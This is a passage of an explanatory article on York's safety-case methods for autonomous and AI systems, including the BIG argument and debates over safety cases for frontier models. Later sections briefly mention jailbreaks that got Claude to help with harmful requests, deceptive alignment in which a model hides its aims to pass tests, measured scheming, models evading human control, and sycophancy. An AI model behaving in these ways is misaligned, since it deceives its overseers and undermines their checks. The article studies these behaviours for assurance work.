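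Recognising the boundary usually requires an approximation. A car might treat its automatic wipers switching to high speed as its rainfall limit, provided this happens before the rain becomes too heavy for the car. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a simple limit of 12 km/h. Developers also have to prevent the system from switching rapidly back and forth when conditions are close to the limit.

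Hawkins and colleagues give several reasons for caution about handing control to a person when a system leaves its operating context. Drivers have taken around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an autonomous car, and at 70 mph a car travels about 1.1 kilometres in that time. People are also bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, and they lose skills they don't practise. When they do have to take over, it is often because conditions have become unusually difficult.

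Developers therefore need a strategy for keeping the risk as low as possible, with or without a human's help. A submersible that has gone too deep can rise, and a satellite that has lost contact with the ground can point its solar panels at the sun and listen for commands. But an autonomous car in extreme weather can't change the weather, and it has other road users to protect. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine.

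The last stage is verification. Tests on the real system provide the most direct evidence but can't cover every situation. Simulations can cover more, if they are realistic enough. A mathematical proof covers every case in a model, but developers still have to show that the model matches the real system. The guidance recommends combining proof with testing.

McDermid and colleagues complain that general safety frameworks for autonomous systems tend to lack objective criteria for compliance. SACE goes further by specifying activities and documents that an assessor can check. But it requires "sufficient" hazard analysis, mitigation and test coverage without defining how much is sufficient, so two competent assessors could still reach opposite conclusions about the same safety case.

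### Keeping the argument up to date

The top claim in a SACE argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but the procedure covers only work done before the system enters service. Burton and colleagues expect the first safety case for an autonomous system to misjudge some of the system's risks. They suggest using data from the system in service to check and correct the original argument.

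Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli had earlier proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which developers keep revising as evidence arrives from the system in use. Suppose the argument for the office robot depends on the assumption that the robot will rarely meet children, and a nursery then opens in the building. Someone has to notice the change, find every claim that relies on that assumption, and decide whether the robot can keep running. A GSN diagram makes the affected claims easier to find because it links claims to the assumptions behind them.

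Burton and colleagues describe their proposals in this area as largely aspirational. They report some early validation on the treatment of an irregular heartbeat after chest surgery. They think automatic updates are most likely to work for the semantic gap. Software might detect that a risk is higher than stated in the safety case, but a person would still have to decide whether to accept the residual risk.

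### What the demonstrator projects tried

The programme's 26 demonstrator projects were its main chance to try such ideas in practice. Together they were worth more than £5.5m, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. Many began before York had finished its methods, so not all of them tested SACE. For example, one project on autonomous vehicles reported in 2020 and another on fruit-picking robots in 2021, both before SACE was published.

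One healthcare project dealt with the AI Clinician, the sepsis system from Imperial College London. Sepsis causes low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Doctors disagree about the right balance between the two. The AI Clinician uses 48 variables to assign each patient to one of 750 states, then recommends one of five levels of each treatment for a four-hour period. Burton and colleagues note that it generally recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than patients received.

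The system considers only the patient's current state, as shown in the electronic record. A doctor at the bedside might see that a patient already has too much fluid when, judging by the record alone, more would seem right. The doctor makes the final decision, but this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because doctors who accept the system's advice without question have in effect handed over the decision. Those who always form their own opinion first get less use out of the system. Tests of the algorithm alone can't show how doctors will use its advice when they are busy.

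The algorithm itself is also hard to test. The most direct test would be to follow its recommendations and compare the results with standard care, but this could harm patients if the recommendations were bad. Its developers instead used past records to estimate how well its recommendations would have worked. This estimate assumes that all patients in the same state are equivalent, although their histories may differ.

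*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards in the treatment of sepsis. Assessors can use such a list to look for dangerous recommendations in past cases without putting anyone at risk. This is easier than proving that the system chooses the best treatment, but it can't reveal a hazard missing from the list.

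Three projects were about ships. One studied how autonomous vessels could stay within safe limits when they leave their planned routes, and another developed ways to detect faults on board. The third, at Swansea University, examined the legal obstacles to operating autonomous ships in UK waters, which a safety case for the ship's software wouldn't cover. These obstacles include the status of seafarers who work on board or in remote control centres on shore.

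*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 of the projects and found a common weakness. Only one had used a method for studying the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, equipment and organisation around the technology. That project, with the Welsh Ambulance Service, adapted an AI system already piloted in Copenhagen. The researchers observed and interviewed people to learn how the system would fit into the service's work, then recommended how the service should use it based on the results.

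Preston and colleagues argue that other projects would have benefited from similar work. An automated driving project, for example, built a neural network to predict how quickly a driver could take back control. Its final report called the framework "human-centred", but the reviewers found that it focused on the driver's interaction with the AI and neglected the wider system. This criticism carries some weight because it comes from York's own researchers.

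The programme also published guidance in an online Body of Knowledge. SACE refers readers to it for help defining the operating context and deciding what is sufficiently safe. The programme left some entries as "to be determined".

### Influence on standards and regulators

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy says in *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all* that the programme has already had "considerable impact" on policy and regulation. The page lists the NHS and the Health and Safety Executive among the organisations York has established relationships with, but it doesn't name any standard or law that York's work changed. It doesn't mention BS 30440, the British standard for AI in healthcare, or ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification for AI in road vehicles. McDermid's seat on the Health and Safety Executive's board and his evidence to the House of Lords show that York had access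 to policymakers, but not that it changed their rules.

ISO/PAS 8800 has something in common with York's approach. While the standard was in development, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reported that its scope stressed the importance of arguing for safety in an assurance case, a broader term that includes safety cases. But this emphasis did not necessarily come from York, because the car industry's existing safety standard, ISO 26262, already required a safety case. Not every regulator had adopted the idea. The same report notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention assurance cases.

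The evidence on British driving law is no stronger. The 2018 Act on insurers' liability came before *Mind the Gaps*, which criticises it as an ad hoc solution. SACE cites the Law Commission's work on automated vehicles, but that shows only that York used this work. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) also discusses the regulation of automated driving, but that is not evidence that regulators followed it.

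The evidence that SACE influenced another engineering method, SACRED, is clearer. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) presents SACRED and describes it as "highly influenced" by SACE. SACRED is for railway systems that exist only as concepts, and is meant to help developers judge whether an autonomous system is feasible before they invest heavily in it.

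## Making a safety case for general-purpose AI models

In both SACE and AMLAS, developers begin by writing down what a system is for and where it will work. For a satellite that looks for wildfires, York's researchers could require the alert system to identify 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images and locate each one to within 200 metres. The developer of a large language model can't write anything like this, because the model learns from vast amounts of text and its users may then have it write software, answer medical questions or draft a contract.

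*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". On this definition, nobody can call a model safe or unsafe until they know how people will use it. Habli complains that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid naming a purpose. A hospital that adopts such a model knows the purpose but usually can't examine the model or its training data closely enough to estimate the likelihood of harm.

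Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover what a model can do only after training it. The supplier may also change the model later without telling the companies whose products depend on it. Those companies may then hold a safety case for a model they no longer use.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for the safety of a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. "Upstream" safety concerns the model itself, such as whether it can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. York's earlier methods all addressed downstream safety.

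### The BIG argument from the top down

In March 2025 the Centre published a four-layer framework meant to cover both. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls it Balanced (it weighs safety against other values, such as privacy), Integrated (it links ethical claims to technical ones) and Grounded (it follows established safety practice).

| Layer | Main claim | Source |
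|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The use of the system is ethically acceptable | PRAISE |
| Whole system | The system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life | SACE |
| Model trained for one purpose | The model meets its share of the system's safety requirements | AMLAS |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | Adapted from AI safety researchers |

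A developer who adapts a general-purpose model to a particular job may need both of the lower layers. For example, if a medical chatbot looks up clinical documents before it answers, the argument for that feature can go in the AMLAS layer.

The ethical layer comes from Porter, Habli and colleagues (2024), in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*. They borrowed four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and distribute benefits and risks justly. A fifth, transparency, supports the others. They consider a system's use ethically acceptable if no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

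The team's example is an imaginary robo-taxi service that runs from a city's main railway station within an area five miles wide. They draw up three tables showing who benefits, who bears the remaining risks, and whose autonomy the service constrains. Passengers get cheaper travel. Pedestrians may get cleaner air, but the cars film them and could hit them. Human taxi drivers may lose their jobs.

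The team then looks for groups that bear risks and get nothing in return. If the taxi drivers are in that position and nobody can find a way to compensate them, Porter and colleagues think the service shouldn't run. The team also checks whether the service would deepen existing inequalities, for instance because disabled passengers can't use it. Finally, engineers and representatives of the affected groups negotiate the remaining trade-offs by reflective equilibrium, the method *Mind the Gaps* proposed for deciding what a car should do. The council might agree to publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if the air gets worse, and the drivers might get retraining.

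Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure psychological harm or loss of privacy, and how much of either is tolerable. They also worry that the richest participants could hold out for a deal that favours themselves. They respond to Munn, who calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. PRAISE answers the first complaint by defining its terms and giving teams a place to argue about conflicts between principles. But only a regulator or a customer could force a company to use PRAISE.

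### One hazard, followed down to the training code

The BIG paper's fullest example is a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of vasopressors for patients with sepsis. At the top level of the argument, a hospital would have to argue that the benefits to patients justify the risks to them. The system layer covers one of those risks, a sudden change of dose. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

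In the model layer, Habli and colleagues measure this hazard by counting large dose changes. They define a change as large if two consecutive doses differ by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The original model recommended a large change in 756 of 2,160 cases (35%), while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases.

The researchers gave the model information about how much the dose was changing. They also added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

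$$\lambda_2 \max(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\ 0)$$

Here $V_{\text{change}}$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda_2$ sets the weight of the penalty. Changes of up to 0.75 carry no penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the size of the change. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of cases.

An assessor can trace this chain from a patient's blood pressure to a single term in the training code, but it still falls short of a safety case. The new rate is nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The example gives no acceptable limit and doesn't show whether the retrained model treats sepsis as well as the original did. The comparison with clinicians is also hard to reconcile with Habli's warning in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* against using doctors' past performance as the main benchmark, since it may not suit new situations.

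Unlike the sepsis model, which has only one job, a general-purpose model can have several dangerous capabilities, so developers consider each in turn. They argue either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that something reduces the risk, such as restrictions around the model, trustworthy behaviour, or oversight by credible AI advisers. They also have to define "unacceptable" and "credible".

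The BIG paper doesn't work through a case of this kind. Its example is a set of tests that the British and American government AI safety institutes ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The American institute found that "jailbreaks", prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, could get Claude to help with harmful requests. Habli and colleagues respond that a model's own safeguards are only one of several controls, and that developers must justify the whole set. They don't attempt that justification for Claude, but they call for case studies and describe research on safety arguments for frontier models as at an early stage. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page about the framework, *The BIG Argument*, makes the stronger claim that it "enables and supports the safe deployment of frontier AI models".

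### The safety cases AI researchers proposed

York adapted its bottom layer from *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen. The paper focuses on whether a model is safe to deploy for a set period, and orders its arguments by how dangerous the model's capabilities are. The developer of a weak model can argue that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, which the paper defines as an event that causes thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. As models become more capable, developers have to rely on controls, then on evidence that the model is trustworthy, and finally on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

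In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues considered a wider range of hazards, including models helping people make weapons. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research priority the same year. Its researchers have since helped write partial examples. One, a template for arguing that a model can't carry out new kinds of cyberattack, relies heavily on tests of the model's abilities. As Lee and colleagues explain, modern AI systems are too opaque for developers to prove such a claim by analysis.

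One good reason to work this way is that a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whether its developer sells it as a tutor or as a programming assistant. Habli and colleagues accept this in the BIG paper and compare such capabilities to a *common cause failure*, in which one fault disables several parts of a system at once. Another is that a developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it, and tests of that model are the most direct evidence available.

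### York's objections

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls these proposals "alignment safety cases" and argues that they use the name of an engineering practice but too few of its methods. Clymer's and Buhl's teams both justify safety cases partly by their use in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI developers use the techniques those industries use. The point is sound, but the evidence that safety cases work in those industries is weak, as the BIG paper acknowledges.

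The most important objection from Feakins and colleagues is that alignment safety cases depend too much on testing the finished model. Airliners are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights only add to that evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to justify their earlier choices too, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't read. They also criticise work from the AI Security Institute for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, because they think the organisation matters more as systems become more capable.

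They also find it unclear what counts as a hazard. For example, they question whether accidentally training a model to pursue the wrong goal is a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage. Under York's own definition it is a hazard regardless, because the definition covers every potential source of harm and treats severity separately. Clymer's threshold limits only the scope of one analysis, but it does exclude smaller harms, such as the psychological effects of a chatbot that flatters its users.

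Some of the complaints about technique are stronger than others. Feakins and colleagues identify a real gap in the cyberattack template, which gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. Their objection to the phrase "national security safety case" is weaker. They object because engineers have traditionally kept safety and security apart, but the BIG paper, which Habli also co-wrote, calls for closer integration of the two.

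### York's sample argument

Feakins and colleagues illustrate the approach they would prefer with a sketch of an argument in GSN. Its top goal is "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". One branch deals with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well during training and testing. The other deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each branch has goals for development, deployment and post-deployment, with evidence under each goal.

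The sketch has some of the faults they find in others' work. Its goals also rest directly on evidence. GSN allows this, but the reader has to work out why the evidence is sufficient. The top goal covers only catastrophes, the same restriction they question in Clymer's proposal. They call CBRN capabilities a "hazardous event", but they define that as an event that can cause harm, and a capability isn't an event. The evidence comes from published research by several organisations, so the sketch can't show that any particular model is safe.

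Their separate example of reducing the risk from CBRN weapons has a more serious problem, because it doesn't estimate the remaining chance that the model will help someone make a weapon. That is the risk the developer has to accept or reject. In the example, developers can't remove every dangerous passage from the training data, so they train the model on people's ratings of its answers. They then add *deliberative alignment*, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it responds. At the end, the person responsible may accept the residual risk, but the only risk named there is that the model has become more inclined to flatter its users, a side effect of training on ratings.

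York's best reason for looking beyond tests is deceptive alignment, because a model that hides its aims could pass them. But nobody can calculate how a change in training will affect a language model's behaviour the way an aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker spar will affect a wing's strength. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut a measure of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those figures come from testing the trained model, so the evidence for this development choice is only as good as the tests. The sepsis researchers also had to test their model to find out what effect the new penalty had.

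Feakins and colleagues recognise that a catastrophe could be so severe that even a negligible chance of it seems unacceptable. They suggest that the "as low as reasonably practicable" test eases this problem, because a company using it weighs the cost of each further reduction in risk against its value. If the possible harm is unlimited, however, every reduction is worth an unlimited amount, and the company can never stop reducing the risk. Putting a number on the harm helps only a little. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average, which would justify enormous spending, but nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to know whether a safeguard has lowered it by that much.

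### Risk reports and what developers publish

Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2025, argued that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Developers writing a safety case have to defend the conclusion that a risk is acceptable, whereas in a risk report they can conclude that the risk is high or unknown.

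Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies mainly to the alignment version. But the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case worked in the established tradition and still assumed that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave's proposed remedy, the "risk case", resembles what Greenblatt wants.

Clymer's team suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that having both would be a bad idea. Under Hawkins's 2025 method, authors already look for flaws in their own arguments, and a separate risk case could give that job to someone with less stake in the answer.

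By late 2025, the main developers were publishing parts of what York wants. Anthropic had released sketches of safety cases for more dangerous models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm, and provided for safety cases to show that the company had sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also published system cards or model cards, which describe a model's risks, tests and safeguards.

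Feakins and colleagues regard much of this as risk assessment, even if it isn't called that. They set a higher standard, which requires a log of hazards with an action for each one, a record of decisions from the start of development, and a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the residual risk. A system card and a sketched argument don't provide all of that. Frontier AI also lacked an established industry standard like ISO 26262, from which carmakers derive safety requirements.

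Companies that build someone else's model into their products have even less to base a safety case on. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG argument to engineers who use closed models in safety-critical systems, and describes the unsolved problems.

### Frontier AI in cars and in safety engineering

The Centre is studying one such use in SAFER-ADS, a project on frontier AI in fully automated driving. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, gave the project £460,000 from its £59m Safeguarded AI programme, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025). The team, led by Simon Burton, planned to simulate real driving situations, examine how a safety argument changes when a general model replaces narrow components such as object classifiers, and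 write a safety case compatible with existing car standards.

David Dalrymple, the director of the funding programme, wants to prove that developers can give quantitative safety guarantees for AI. One route to such guarantees is mathematical verification, but Feakins and colleagues expect this to be difficult for general-purpose neural networks because it has been difficult for much simpler software. Jie Zou of the SAFER-ADS team has been exploring *structural causal world models* as an aid to safety assurance, in a series of posts that the Centre for Assuring Autonomy began publishing in June 2026. A world model is an AI system's internal picture of its surroundings, which it can use to predict what will happen next.

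York's researchers have also considered using language models to do safety engineering. In spring 2024, Kester Clegg investigated whether these models have enough information to reason about system failures as human analysts do. By the last of his three posts for the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, he had found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was not following his instructions.

Models have improved greatly since then, but Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, raises an objection that better models won't remove. He argues that a hazard analysis is valuable mainly for what engineers learn about their system while doing it, which nobody can judge from the finished document. A team could therefore use a model to generate an excellent list of hazards and understand its system no better than before. This would be a new way to produce the "paper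 safety" that Haddon-Cave condemned. Alexander doesn't rule out using generative AI for this work, but he advises great caution.

He is more worried about letting generative AI control safety-critical equipment directly, for example by choosing a patient's treatment or turning spoken instructions into a car's movements. He says this could be "extremely dangerous", because the technology has almost none of the guarantees engineers expect from safety-critical software. He wants laboratory research, common standards across industries and specialised methods of safety analysis to come first. SAFER-ADS, which runs only in simulation, is an example of this preparatory research.
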